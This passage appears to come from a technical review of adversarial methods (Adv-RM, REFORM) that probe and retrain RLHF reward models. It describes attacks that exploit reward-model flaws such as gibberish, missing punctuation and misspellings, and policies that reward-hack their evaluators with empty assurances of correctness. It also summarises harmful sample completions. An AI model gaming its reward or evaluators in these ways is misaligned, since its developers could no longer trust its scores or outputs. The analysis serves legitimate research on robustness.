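| Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron 70B | Over-optimisation | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
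| Nemotron 340B | Over-optimisation | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper's introduction gives the success rate against these models as "over 80%". That fits the human results, which average 87%, and the 79% for Nemotron 340B is within sampling error of 80%. It is less accurate for the language-model judges. Five of the nine Adv-RM figures in the table exceed 80%, and the lowest is 24%.

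That lowest figure comes from Llama 405B's judgements of the attacks on Nemotron 70B, where human annotators put the success rate at 83%. The standard errors are about 4 and 5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language-model judges can underestimate the success rate because adversarial responses may fool them too. Llama 405B also seems to have a high threshold for judging a response worse, since it did so for at most 2% of TextFooler's attempts. But it agreed closely with the annotators about Adv-RM's attacks on the other two targets. Of the three targets, only Nemotron 70B was trained from a Llama model, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe, so it may share some errors with Llama 405B. The attacks on the three targets also contained different flaws, which could explain why the judge and the annotators disagreed on only one of them. Nobody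 has tested which explanation is right.

Whatever the cause, the gap shows that which attacks are kept depends heavily on the quality check. A scheme that relied on Llama 405B to confirm attacks on Nemotron 70B would have discarded most of the responses that people recognised as worse.

### The flaws that the attacker found

The attacks exposed a different weakness in each target. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Nemotron 70B to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. This is partly a result of the design, because the attacker was trained to get low scores from Nemotron 70B whenever it attacked the other two models.

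A reader would notice these gross defects at once. It is hard to dispute that the responses are overrated, so they are fairly safe to label as rejected when Bukharin and colleagues retrain the reward model. The defects don't look much like the habits that policies pick up in ordinary RLHF, such as excessive length, heavy formatting or agreement with whatever the user says.

The objective favours obvious defects over subtle ones. Suppose the target scores a subtly flawed response 1.5 and the second model scores it −0.5. This response earns an attack reward of 6.5, compared with 26.5 for the response with gibberish in the middle, and it would not pass the filter. An attacker that can produce both will learn to produce the gibberish. The search therefore misses subtle faults, even those the second model detects, as long as cruder ones work.

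### Responses that both reward models overrate

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if all the reward models score it highly. These misses are systematic because the objective penalizes responses that the second model scores highly. For example, if a flattering but wrong answer scores 2.5 from the target and 2 from the second model, its attack reward is 2.5 − 20 = −17.5, so training steers the attacker away from it, as it would from a good answer.

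A little algebra shows why a different λ would not help. Afrin and Shihab split a reward model's score into the true quality of the response and an error, and they separate errors that all the models share from errors that belong to one model. Write q for true quality, c for the shared error and u₁ and u₂ for the two models' own errors. Then

r₁ = q + c + u₁ and r₂ = q + c + u₂

and Adv-RM's objective becomes

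r₁ − λ × r₂ = −(λ − 1) × (q + c) + u₁ − λ × u₂

True quality q and shared error c enter the attack reward only as the sum q + c, so a response with a quality of 2 and no shared error earns the same reward as one with a quality of −1 and a shared error of 3.

Afrin and Shihab proved the general version, for any number of reward models. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. The shared error therefore cannot be calculated from the scores alone. Calculating it requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about the errors. Adding reward models to Adv-RM, or combining their scores differently, would not remove this limit.

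The last term of the objective, −λ × u₂, also rewards the attacker for finding good responses that the second model badly underrates, because u₂ is then a large negative number. If the target correctly scores a good answer 1.5 and the second model wrongly scores it −2.5, the attacker gets a reward of 26.5, the same as for a truly overrated answer. In the attacks on the Nemotron models, the annotators did not judge the attacker's response to be worse in 17% of the pairs for the 70B model and 21% for the 340B model. Some of these responses may be good ones that the second model underrated, and other pairs may have been ties.

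The success rates measure the share of the attacker's responses that really are bad. They don't measure how many of the target's errors the attacker finds, so a method could score 100% while missing every error that the two models share.

### How much reward models share their errors

The size of this gap depends on how often two reward models make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models with different pretraining seeds helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. They used groups of five reward models to choose among summaries and measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting model's. The rate was 85.3% on average for single reward models, 87.3% for groups that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and 90% for groups with different pretraining seeds.

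The two reward models in Adv-RM's simulation were relatively similar. Both started from the same Llama model and were trained on the same labels in a different order. They still disagreed enough for the attacker to succeed on nearly every prompt, which is an encouraging sign that it can find errors the two models don't share. But models this similar probably also have the most errors in common, and the simulation did not count those.

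The released models are more varied, but they share some of their training data. *HelpSteer2* is a set of about 10,000 human-rated pairs of responses, and Nemotron 70B was trained on its ratings and on preferences from the same annotators. The 340B reward model was also trained on HelpSteer2, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs among the roughly 82,000 used to train the Skywork models. If the annotators had a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident answers, Nemotron 70B and the two target models it was used to check could all have learned it.

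Eisenstein and colleagues documented five errors of this kind. They trained policies against groups of reward models with different pretraining seeds and looked for changes in style that every model in a group rewarded. A chat assistant came to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. When the reward models scored summaries for overall quality, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Averaging the models' scores did not prevent any of these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. An Adv-RM attacker trained against any two of those models would have gained little reward from writing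 lists, because both models would have scored them highly.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about policy training. When the members of an ensemble share a bias, adding more members makes the resulting policy converge to the one that suits the biased average.

Studies of language models as judges suggest that choosing a second model from another company would not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, with the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli summarises such overlap as an effective number of judges:

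n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, a pair of models with that correlation would be worth about 1.4.

More capable judges can share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs from RewardBench. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The correlation between these models' errors and those of much smaller open-weight models was only 0.07.

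A second reward model that is very different from the target might therefore expose errors that a similar model would miss. But the small judges in that study were right only about two-thirds of the time, and Adv-RM multiplies the second model's score by about ten. A weak second model would share fewer of the target's errors, but it would also lead the attacker to more good responses that the second model underrates. The study's figures come from general language models judging ordinary benchmark items, so they give only a rough idea of how two reward models would behave on text from an attacker.

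### A group of evaluators that a policy still exploited

Rentschler and Roberts (January 2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* that optimisation can find errors that several models share. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

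When the model being trained served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and repetitions of the final answer.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of three models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before. The policy again learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded, even though the solutions were wrong.

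The policy in this experiment was optimized to score well with all four evaluators at once, whereas an Adv-RM attacker is optimized to find responses on which two reward models disagree, so the experiment did not test Adv-RM. But if one of the evaluators that endorsed the formulas had been the target and another the second reward model, the formulas would have earned the attacker a low reward. The experiment therefore produced many responses of the kind that Adv-RM cannot find. However, the evaluators were small and not all of them endorsed the formulas, so some choices of second model might have revealed the problem.

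Evidence from outside the models did help. In another run with a single evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. Most requests to a chat assistant have no correct answer to show, so the nearest equivalent for Adv-RM would be to have people check a small sample of the responses that both reward models score highly. Adv-RM's filter always discards such responses.

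## Adv-RM: retraining the reward model and the effect on RLHF

The Bradley-Terry loss needs two responses to each prompt, so Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial response with one from the starting model. They retrain the reward model on these pairs, then run ordinary RLHF to see whether the policy still learns to exploit the reward model.

### Turning attacks into preference pairs

Each attack that passes the filter becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, and the starting model's response to the same prompt becomes the chosen one. The target reward model must score the chosen response above T, its average score for the starting model's responses to that prompt, which keeps poor answers from being chosen. It must also score the chosen response below the attack, so the target ranks every one of these pairs incorrectly before retraining.

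In the previous section's carpet example, T was 0 and the target gave 1.5 to the advice with gibberish in the middle. An ordinary answer that scores 0.8 can serve as the chosen response, but one that scores 2.0 cannot, because the target already scores it above the attack and the pair would add nothing to its training.

Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. In the experiment with human labels, the original data is HelpSteer2-Preference, which has 6,766 training pairs according to Wang and colleagues, so the attacks make up about one in eight pairs in the combined data. Bukharin and colleagues then train a new attacker against the new reward model and add its attacks to the dataset for the next round. They stop after two rounds, when the attack procedure no longer succeeds.

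The reward model may still have errors after an attack fails. These may be errors that both reward models make, or errors that the attacker could not find in a training run of that length.

### How many of the new labels are wrong

Nobody checks the new pairs by hand, so some of the labels will be wrong. The human ratings of Adv-RM's attacks on released reward models roughly indicate how many. Annotators confirmed that the attack was the worse response in 79% of the pairs for Nemotron 340B, the lowest of the three rates. At that rate, up to 210 of 1,000 training pairs would be ties or would have the better response marked as rejected. The annotators rated only about 50 pairs, so from sampling error alone, that number could be anywhere from about 100 to 320.

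The true figure could also lie outside that range, because Bukharin and colleagues selected the training pairs differently from the attacks they showed annotators. The annotators saw attacks on large released models, while the training pairs came from filtered attacks on 8-billion-parameter reward models, including some from early in the attacker's training. In the simulation, 99.3% of attacks on training prompts met the standard criterion, which would mean about seven wrong labels in 1,000. But that figure covers only the best of four attempts at each prompt, and the judge was the gold model whose labels had trained both reward models.

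The harm from wrong labels depends on how they are distributed. If 21% of the labels were wrong at random, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when the reward model gave the chosen response a 79% chance of being preferred, which is a score gap of log(0.79 / 0.21), or about 1.3. The reward model would still learn to score the attacks lower, but by a smaller margin than with correct labels. Errors concentrated on one kind of response are more damaging. For example, if the second model underrates curt but correct answers, the attacker may learn to write them, and the new reward model will learn from those pairs to score such answers lower.

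The labels would be much less reliable if the scheme relied on plain disagreement between reward models. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained one language model to write responses and another to write alternatives that made five preference models disagree as much as possible about which of the two was better. They flagged pairs that caused more disagreement than 90% of the pairs written by the untrained models. A language model standing in for human judges contradicted the five models' average verdict on only 29.7% of the flagged pairs, so automatically reversing the verdict on all of them would mislabel about 70%.

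Formenti and colleagues propose such pairs as candidates for human labelling, but write that the benefit of correcting the errors "remains to be established". According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving had earlier found that choosing comparisons for annotation by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Adv-RM can skip human annotation only because its objective requires a very low score from the second model, which is a much stronger sign of a bad response than disagreement alone.

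### The RLHF experiments and their baselines

Bukharin and colleagues ran RLHF in two settings. They started both the reward models and the policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the policies with RLOO.

One setting was the simulation from the previous section, with Nemotron 70B as the gold reward model and three random seeds for each method. In the real-data setting, the reward models were trained on the human labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, and Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the Nemotron 70B reward model judged the policies' responses to 128 held-out prompts.

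The first baseline is standard RLHF with a reward model that has seen no attacks. Two more use an ensemble of reward models, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One optimises the average of the models' scores:

reward = mean of the scores

The other also subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean of the scores − λ × standard deviation of the scores

Bukharin and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for this λ, which is separate from the λ in the attack objective. The penalty uses the same signal as Adv-RM, but applies it during policy training. It lowers the reward of responses on which the reward models disagree and does not change the models themselves.

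The last baseline, RRM, also adds automatically labelled pairs to the training data, but it doesn't search for errors. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, start from the observation that a reward model can often predict the annotators' choice without reading the prompt. If 80% of the chosen responses are the longer ones, counting words gives 80% accuracy. They therefore borrow responses from other prompts and apply two rules:

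- A response written for the prompt beats a response written for a different prompt.
- Two responses that were both written for other prompts are tied.

If a prompt asks about red wine on a carpet, then under RRM an answer about carpets that an annotator rejected still beats a long, well-formatted answer about tax returns. Length and formatting therefore no longer predict which answer wins. RRM checks quality by relevance to the prompt, which requires neither a second reward model nor a reference answer.

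In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues used 700,000 original pairs and a 9-billion-parameter model. RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with RRM's labels won 52.5% of length-adjusted comparisons against GPT-4, up from 33.5%, and its responses were shorter.

Bukharin and colleagues tried RRM's borrowed responses as attacks in their simulation, and none succeeded. Their reward model already ranked those pairs correctly, yet training on such pairs still produced a strong baseline. Adding a pair can evidently improve a reward model that already ranks it correctly, perhaps by changing which features the model relies on.

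### Longer stable training, but little improvement at the peak

In the simulation, a policy trained against the ordinary reward model reached its best gold score after about 50 steps, and further training made it worse. With the Adv-RM reward model, the policy showed little reward hacking and its responses did not grow much longer. It matched or outperformed every baseline. However, Bukharin and colleagues found only a small improvement in the peak gold score, and the policies differed mainly in how they performed after the peak.

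The real-data experiment gave a similar result. According to the judges, Adv-RM policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies from standard RLHF. RRM came closest, but its training was less stable. Bukharin and colleagues note that developers could use Adv-RM and RRM together.

The extra stability matters less the better a developer can measure quality during training. With a reliable measure, the developer could stop standard RLHF at its peak and get almost as good a policy. The gold score is such a measure in the simulation, but in practice a developer has the reward model's own score, which keeps rising even as quality declines, and some combination of judges and human spot checks. A policy that stays good for longer gives the developer more margin for error in choosing when to stop.

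It is not obvious why the retraining helps, because the attacks on the released models contained crude defects that ordinary policies seldom develop. One possible explanation is that the new pairs train the reward model to give higher scores to text that resembles the starting model's. In each pair, the chosen response comes from the starting model and the rejected one from a model that has moved away from it. A reward model can fit such pairs partly by learning which source a response came from, as with the golden-versus-sample loss in APO. The resulting preference would restrain the policy much as a KL penalty does. This could account for both findings, because such a restraint delays the decline without raising the peak much.

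Bukharin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a later experiment offers some support. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports RLHF runs with Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters, using reward models that had undergone several other kinds of adversarial training. The policies tended to stay closer to the starting model than policies trained with ordinary reward models, and stronger adversarial training kept them closer still. A language-model judge also preferred their responses, which suggests that the adversarially trained reward models did more than limit how far the policies moved from the starting model.

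### Why RewardBench hardly registers the change

Bukharin and colleagues also scored the reward models on RewardBench, where a reward model has to rank pairs of existing responses. The overall score is the mean of four categories:

| Category | What the pairs compare | Conventional training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A good and a bad answer in ordinary conversation | 97.21 | 96.09 |
| Chat-Hard | A great and a merely good answer | 61.18 | 64.04 |
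| Safety | Refusing and complying with an unsafe request | 85.41 | 85.14 |
| Reasoning | A correct and an incorrect answer in maths or coding | 89.38 | 90.70 |
| Overall | | 83.29 | 83.99 |

The overall gain is 0.70 points, with small losses in Chat and Safety. An accuracy of 83% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so neither overall score is an independent test. Still, the table shows that adding the attacks did not seriously harm the reward model's judgement of ordinary responses.

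A static benchmark is poorly suited to detecting more than that, because none of its responses comes from a policy optimised against the reward model being tested. Retraining on attacks mainly changes the scores of unusual text, which such a benchmark seldom contains. Most of Adv-RM's attacks succeeded against the three released reward models, even though these models did well on RewardBench.

Studies of ordinary reward models have found the same gap between benchmark accuracy and training results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it, and concludes that accuracy may not fully capture over-optimisation.

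*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. Nine of the reward models were reasonably accurate and closely matched the policy in origin and training prompts. They scored between 76.2 and 85.9 on the original RewardBench, but their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, and the lowest-scoring of the nine produced the best policy. Three other reward models, built on an assistant from a different model family, scored higher on RewardBench than any of the nine (88.6 to 89.3). Their policies averaged only 54.5 to 56.4, little better than the starting model's 54.1.

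Malik and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each training run. Their comparison therefore measures peak performance, where Adv-RM also made little difference. It would miss an improvement in how long a policy stays near its peak.

Their result also limits how far Adv-RM's findings generalise. Bukharin and colleagues used the same Llama model as the base for the reward model, the attacker and the policy, which is the favourable case for RLHF in general. Sharing a base model probably helps the attacker too, since an attacker that starts from the same model as the policy is more likely to find the errors the policy would find. A reward model trained for use with many different policies would be a harder test.

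### Why more attacks made the policy worse

Bukharin and colleagues varied the number of attack pairs in the simulation and measured the final policy's gold score. The score was highest with about 1,000 pairs and fell when they used more. They suggest that the attacks are not very diverse, so the reward model overfits when trained on too many of them.

This is plausible because reinforcement learning makes the most rewarding responses more likely, so once an attacker has found one effective defect, training does little to push it towards others. In the attacks on released models, one characteristic flaw stood out for each target. If most of the 1,000 pairs contain the same defect, the reward model can probably learn to penalise it from a fraction of them. Further copies add little information about quality but take up a growing share of the training data. For example, adding 5,000 attack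 pairs to the 6,766 human ones would make attacks 42% of the total.

Mislabelled pairs could also contribute, since their number grows with the number of attacks and they reinforce each other if the errors are of one kind. A larger share of attacks could also make the reward model more likely to score responses by whether they resemble the starting model's, which would eventually penalise a policy for real improvements. The experiment does not separate these effects from low diversity. One way to do so would be to draw the same number of pairs from several attackers with different random seeds.

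A second round of attacks introduces some variety, because the attacker can no longer exploit the first defect in the retrained reward model and has to find another. In the real-data setting, two rounds gave the best policies and further rounds added very little.

### Three times the computing cost

Bukharin and colleagues report the cost in hours on Nvidia A100 processors. A reward model takes 32 GPU-hours, an attacker 192 and a policy 192. Standard RLHF needs one reward model and one policy:

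32 + 192 = 224 GPU-hours

Adv-RM with two rounds needs two attackers and two further reward models on top of that:

224 + 2 × (192 + 32) = 672 GPU-hours

Training the attackers takes 384 of the 448 extra hours. The total includes each run only once, so it excludes the search for a good λ in the attack objective. Bukharin and colleagues tried three values of λ.

Bukharin and colleagues consider the extra compute justified by the gain in robustness. It is harder to justify against RRM, which requires no attacker. They trained RRM with up to five times the original amount of data in added pairs. If training time grows in proportion to the data, that adds at most about 160 GPU-hours, roughly a third of what Adv-RM adds. A developer would have to decide whether Adv-RM's further gain in stability is worth the additional compute.

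### How strong the evidence is

Bukharin and colleagues attacked the retrained reward models with Adv-RM again, and the success rate fell with each round. This is the most direct test of robustness in the paper, but also the easiest for Adv-RM to pass. It shows that a reward model can learn to resist the attack it trained on, but other attacks may still work. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* calls current adversarial training methods for language models short-sighted because they often fail to protect against attacks of a different type. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) also points out that the Adv-RM attacker produces only natural-language responses, so the retraining never covers token sequences that no language model would normally write.

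The RLHF runs are better evidence that retraining helps, because a policy in ordinary RLHF isn't rewarded for making two reward models disagree and so searches differently from the attacker. When the policy takes longer to find exploitable errors after retraining, the retraining has helped against something other than the original attack.

But in the real-data setting, that conclusion depends on model judges, which attacks can also fool. One judge, Llama 405B, missed most of the adversarial responses targeting Nemotron 70B that people recognised as worse. Another judge, Nemotron 70B, is one of the reward models that Adv-RM fooled, and it may share biases with the reward models in the experiment because they trained on the same human data.

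Such errors would not affect all the policies equally. When the judges' scores for a standard RLHF policy fall, its responses have probably become worse in ways that the judges can detect. A score that stays high is harder to interpret, because retraining removes the crude defects that a second reward model can detect, and the policy may then learn subtler ones that the judges also miss, such as confident mistakes or flattery. People rated the attacks in this study, but only models evaluated the trained policies. A blind human comparison of late checkpoints from the two kinds of run would show whether the stability is real.

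The experiments are also small. All the trained policies have 8 billion parameters. With 128 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a single point on a training curve is weak evidence, and the small difference between the best policies would be hard to confirm. A decline that continues over many checkpoints is easier to detect, so the finding about longer stable training is more secure than the finding about the best policies. The simulation supports the finding about stability with three seeds per method and a gold score that the policies never optimised directly. However, because the gold model also labelled the training data, the attack pairs were probably cleaner than a developer could expect with human data.

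## REFORM and TOMPA: attackers guided only by the target reward model

REFORM, the scheme of Pathmanathan and Huang, uses a language model that has learned to write the kind of response that annotators rejected. The target reward model influences the attacker's choice of each word, which should produce a bad response with a high score. Unlike Adv-RM, REFORM does not train a new attacker by reinforcement learning in every round or rely on a second reward model to recognise bad responses.

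Like APO, REFORM labels a response by its source. APO's label becomes less accurate as the policy improves. REFORM avoids this problem because its attacker has learned to write bad responses and doesn't improve. The accuracy of REFORM's labels still depends on how bad those responses remain when the target reward model guides the attacker.

### Steering the attacker one token at a time

To make the attacker, Pathmanathan and Huang swap the chosen and rejected labels in the preference data and train a language model on the result. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, REFORM takes the five tokens with the highest probability under the attacker, adds each in turn to the text so far, and has the target score the five versions. It then picks the token with the highest value of

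r(prompt, text so far + token) + α × log p(token)

where p is the attacker's probability for the token and α sets how much that probability counts. The first term raises the target's score, and the second keeps the text fluent and close to what the attacker would have written anyway.

Suppose the attacker is answering the question about red wine on a carpet and has begun with "Scrub the stain hard with", which is already poor advice. With α = 0.5 and only three candidates per step, the next three steps might go as follows:

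| Step | Candidate | Attacker's probability | Target's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bleach | 0.60 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| 1 | hot | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| 1 | **professional** | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | bleach | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 2 | **-grade** | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | care | 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | **bleach** | 0.90 | 1.4 | 1.35 |
| 3 | cleaner | 0.06 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 3 | solvent | 0.03 | 1.5 | −0.25 |

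The attacker ends up recommending "professional-grade bleach", which would ruin the carpet just as plain bleach would, but scores 1.4 instead of 0.2. In the second and third steps, the candidate with the highest score is not chosen because the attacker gives it too low a probability.

The third step also shows how the method can fail. If the target had scored "cleaner" at 3.0, its total would have been 1.59, and the attacker would have recommended a carpet cleaner, a fairly sensible answer. A reward model is right more often than not, so raising its score tends to make a response better as well as more overrated. REFORM relies on the attacker's tendency to write bad responses to outweigh that improvement.

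The target also has to score partial responses, although it was trained on complete ones. Ideally, each token's score would be the average score of all the ways the response could continue, but computing that would take far too long. Pathmanathan and Huang instead use the target's score for the partial text. They call this theoretically imperfect, but earlier work on reward-guided decoding had found it adequate. A response of 512 tokens, the maximum in their code, still requires 2,560 evaluations by the target. However, the search needs only the target's scores and no reinforcement learning.

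### Good responses that score too low

REFORM also runs the procedure in reverse to find good responses that the target underrates. The generator is now a model trained on the original preferences, so it should write good responses, and REFORM selects the tokens that lower the target's score.

The formula for this step contains an error in some versions of the paper. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, the first version, gave the rule as choosing the token that minimises

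r(prompt, text so far + token) + α × log p(token)

and the latest preprint has the same formula. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so minimising this sum would favour unlikely tokens. Take two tokens that both lead to a score of −1, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.01. With α = 0.5 the sums are −1.05 and −3.30, so the rule would choose the token that the generator almost never writes. That is the opposite of the stated purpose, which is to keep the text coherent.

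The error seems to be only a misprint. In Pathmanathan and Huang's workshop version of the paper, the second term has a minus sign, which favours likely tokens. The code in the appendix also favours them. It reverses the sign of the target's score, turns the five results into probabilities, and adds the generator's own probabilities.

The code also differs from all the printed formulas in that it converts the sums into probabilities once more and draws a token at random, rather than taking the best one. If the helper function works as its comments describe, then at the code's temperature of 0.6, even a token that the generator gives a probability of 1 and the target strongly favours would be drawn only about 74% of the time, so at least a quarter of the tokens would be other candidates from the top five. This may explain why many of the published examples are full of misspelled words and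 stray capitals, which neither term of the formula favours.

### When reversed preferences give the wrong label

A model trained on swapped labels learns whatever distinguished the rejected responses from the chosen ones. In a safety dataset, that is often compliance with a harmful request, so the model learns to comply and its responses are recognisably bad. In other data the difference may be slight, because an annotator choosing between two good answers still rejects one. Training a model to prefer those rejected answers doesn't teach it to write bad ones.

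The labels also come from the same annotations as the target reward model. If annotators tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, a model trained on the swapped labels would learn to disagree with the user, including when the user is wrong. REFORM would then label that model's honest corrections as bad and could not find the flattering answers that the target overrates. Adv-RM has a similar limit when its two reward models were trained on labels from the same annotators.

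Pathmanathan and Huang mention that, instead of training a generator on preferences, a developer could use the target reward model to steer an ordinary model towards good or bad responses during generation. This would take fewer resources but weaken the check further, because the target would supply both the evidence that a response is bad and the high score that contradicts it. Any flaw the target failed to detect would be missing from that evidence too.

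### Retraining on corrected pairs

REFORM attacks only the prompts from the 5% of training preference pairs on which the target reward model has the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, the pairs it already ranks correctly with the most confidence. That is about 2,100 of the 42,537 pairs in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and 3,800 of the 75,077 in BeaverTails, a dataset of human preferences about safety.

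This seems a strange choice, since low-loss pairs have the weakest pull on the reward model during training. Pathmanathan and Huang base it on their earlier work on data poisoning, in which such pairs had a strong influence on what the reward model learned. For each pair, REFORM generates an underrated version of the chosen response and an overrated version of the rejected one. It keeps a new response only if the target now gets the order wrong:

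- The underrated response must score below the original rejected response. It becomes the chosen response in a new pair with that response.
- The overrated response must score above the original chosen response. It becomes the rejected response in a new pair with that response.

In one published example, a user wants to put something in a friend's shampoo as a prank. The target reward model gave 3.23 to the chosen answer, which suggested glitter or confetti, and 0.73 to the rejected one, which suggested cat litter and crushed vitamins. REFORM then produced a rambling refusal that scored −3.56. The original pair has a gap of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08. The new pair, with the refusal as the chosen response and the same rejected answer, has a gap of −4.29 and a loss of 4.30, and its gradient with respect to the scores is about 13 times as large.

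The label on this pair is doubtful. The refusal contains nonsense words and treats a harmless prank as possibly illegal. Many users would find the refusal worse than the answer with cat litter and vitamins, though it is safer because those could cause an allergic reaction. The filter cannot catch such a case because it checks only the scores.

The other published examples vary in quality. The best example of an overrated response comes from a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 14B. A user asks how to make a partner feel inferior, and the chosen response, which advises against it, scores 0.50. The adversarial response recommends mockery and even physical abuse, and scores 4.16. In another example, from a Mistral 7B reward model, the user asks how to steal personal data, and the chosen, rejected and adversarial responses all comply. The adversarial response, which differs mainly in its spelling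 and nonsensical details, scores 6.03, against 3.38 for the chosen one. It is badly written but not clearly more harmful.

Pathmanathan and Huang add the new pairs to the original data and train the reward model again from scratch. They measured its accuracy on 512 unmodified test pairs from each dataset:

| Mistral 7B reward model | Helpful and Harmless | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.28% | 68.75% |
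| REFORM, trained from scratch on all pairs | 62.69% | 67.01% |
| Original, fine-tuned on the new pairs only | | 51.51% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing its internal representations | | 52.32% |

With 512 pairs, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the losses from full retraining could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on the new pairs alone reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. As with APO's golden pairs, the automatic labels are useful only when combined with human ones.

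### Overrated responses were no easier to find than with simpler methods

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with two methods that do not use the target to guide the search. One asks a language model to alter a response at random. The other, from earlier work on explaining reward models, asks it to make the response better or worse in one named respect, such as clarity, harmlessness or verbosity. They used three measures:

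- Appropriateness is how closely the new response matches the original in harmfulness. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, each rated harmfulness from 1 for a complete refusal to 5 for full compliance.
- Readability is (400 − perplexity) / 400, where perplexity is how unpredictable the text is to GPT-2, an older language model. Fluent text has a low perplexity.
- The misspecification rate is the share of test prompts on which the new response reverses the target's ranking.

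REFORM did clearly better than the two simpler methods at finding good responses that the target underrated, which are errors that discourage the policy from good behaviour. But they did about as well as REFORM at finding overrated responses, which are the errors that reward hacking exploits.

REFORM could have found more overrated responses with a wider search. When Pathmanathan and Huang let the target reward model choose among ten or more tokens instead of five, the misspecification rate for these responses rose but readability fell. They kept the limit at five to keep meaningless text out of the training data.

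The two directions may differ because it is easier to lower a good response's score than to raise a bad response's score without improving the response. Misspellings, odd capitals and rambling can push a good response below a bad one, and steering a generator token by token produces many of each.

Using the target reward model in the search helps mainly because it can reveal flaws nobody thought to look for. Against the Qwen reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang found refusals that switched into Chinese although the user had written in English. One such refusal scored −0.60, while a fluent answer explaining how to sell drugs scored 1.23. Testing a list of attributes such as clarity and verbosity would probably have missed this weakness. They did not see it in the Mistral reward model.

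The three measures do not show how many of the discovered responses are valid failures. The misspecification rate counts every reversed ranking, whether or not the response has kept its quality, and appropriateness is averaged separately over all responses. A method could score fairly well on both even if many of the reversals came from responses whose quality had changed. Appropriateness also covers only harmfulness, so a garbled refusal can get a perfect score as a substitute for a clear one. People rated Adv-RM's attacks but did not rate these examples.

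### Robustness to edited responses

To test the retrained reward models, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama 3 70B edit the chosen response in each test pair in four ways: making it longer, putting harmful words in capitals, repeating them or misspelling them. They then measured how far the reward model's accuracy fell when it compared the edited response with the original rejected one. The drop is a percentage of the accuracy before editing, so a fall from 64% to 48% counts as 25%.

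In the version that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang reported an average robustness improvement of 35% to 45% across the Mistral and Qwen reward models. REFORM also did better on average than RRM, which adds responses from other prompts. Capitalisation was the exception, with slightly worse results.

These edits closely resemble the flaws in REFORM's own training examples. The appendix describes individual failures as "misspellings", "verbose response" and "capitalization of harmful words". The edits were new to the original reward model, but the retrained one had already seen many like them. The test also changes only the chosen response, so it measures whether the reward model still underrates good responses, not whether it overrates edited bad ones.

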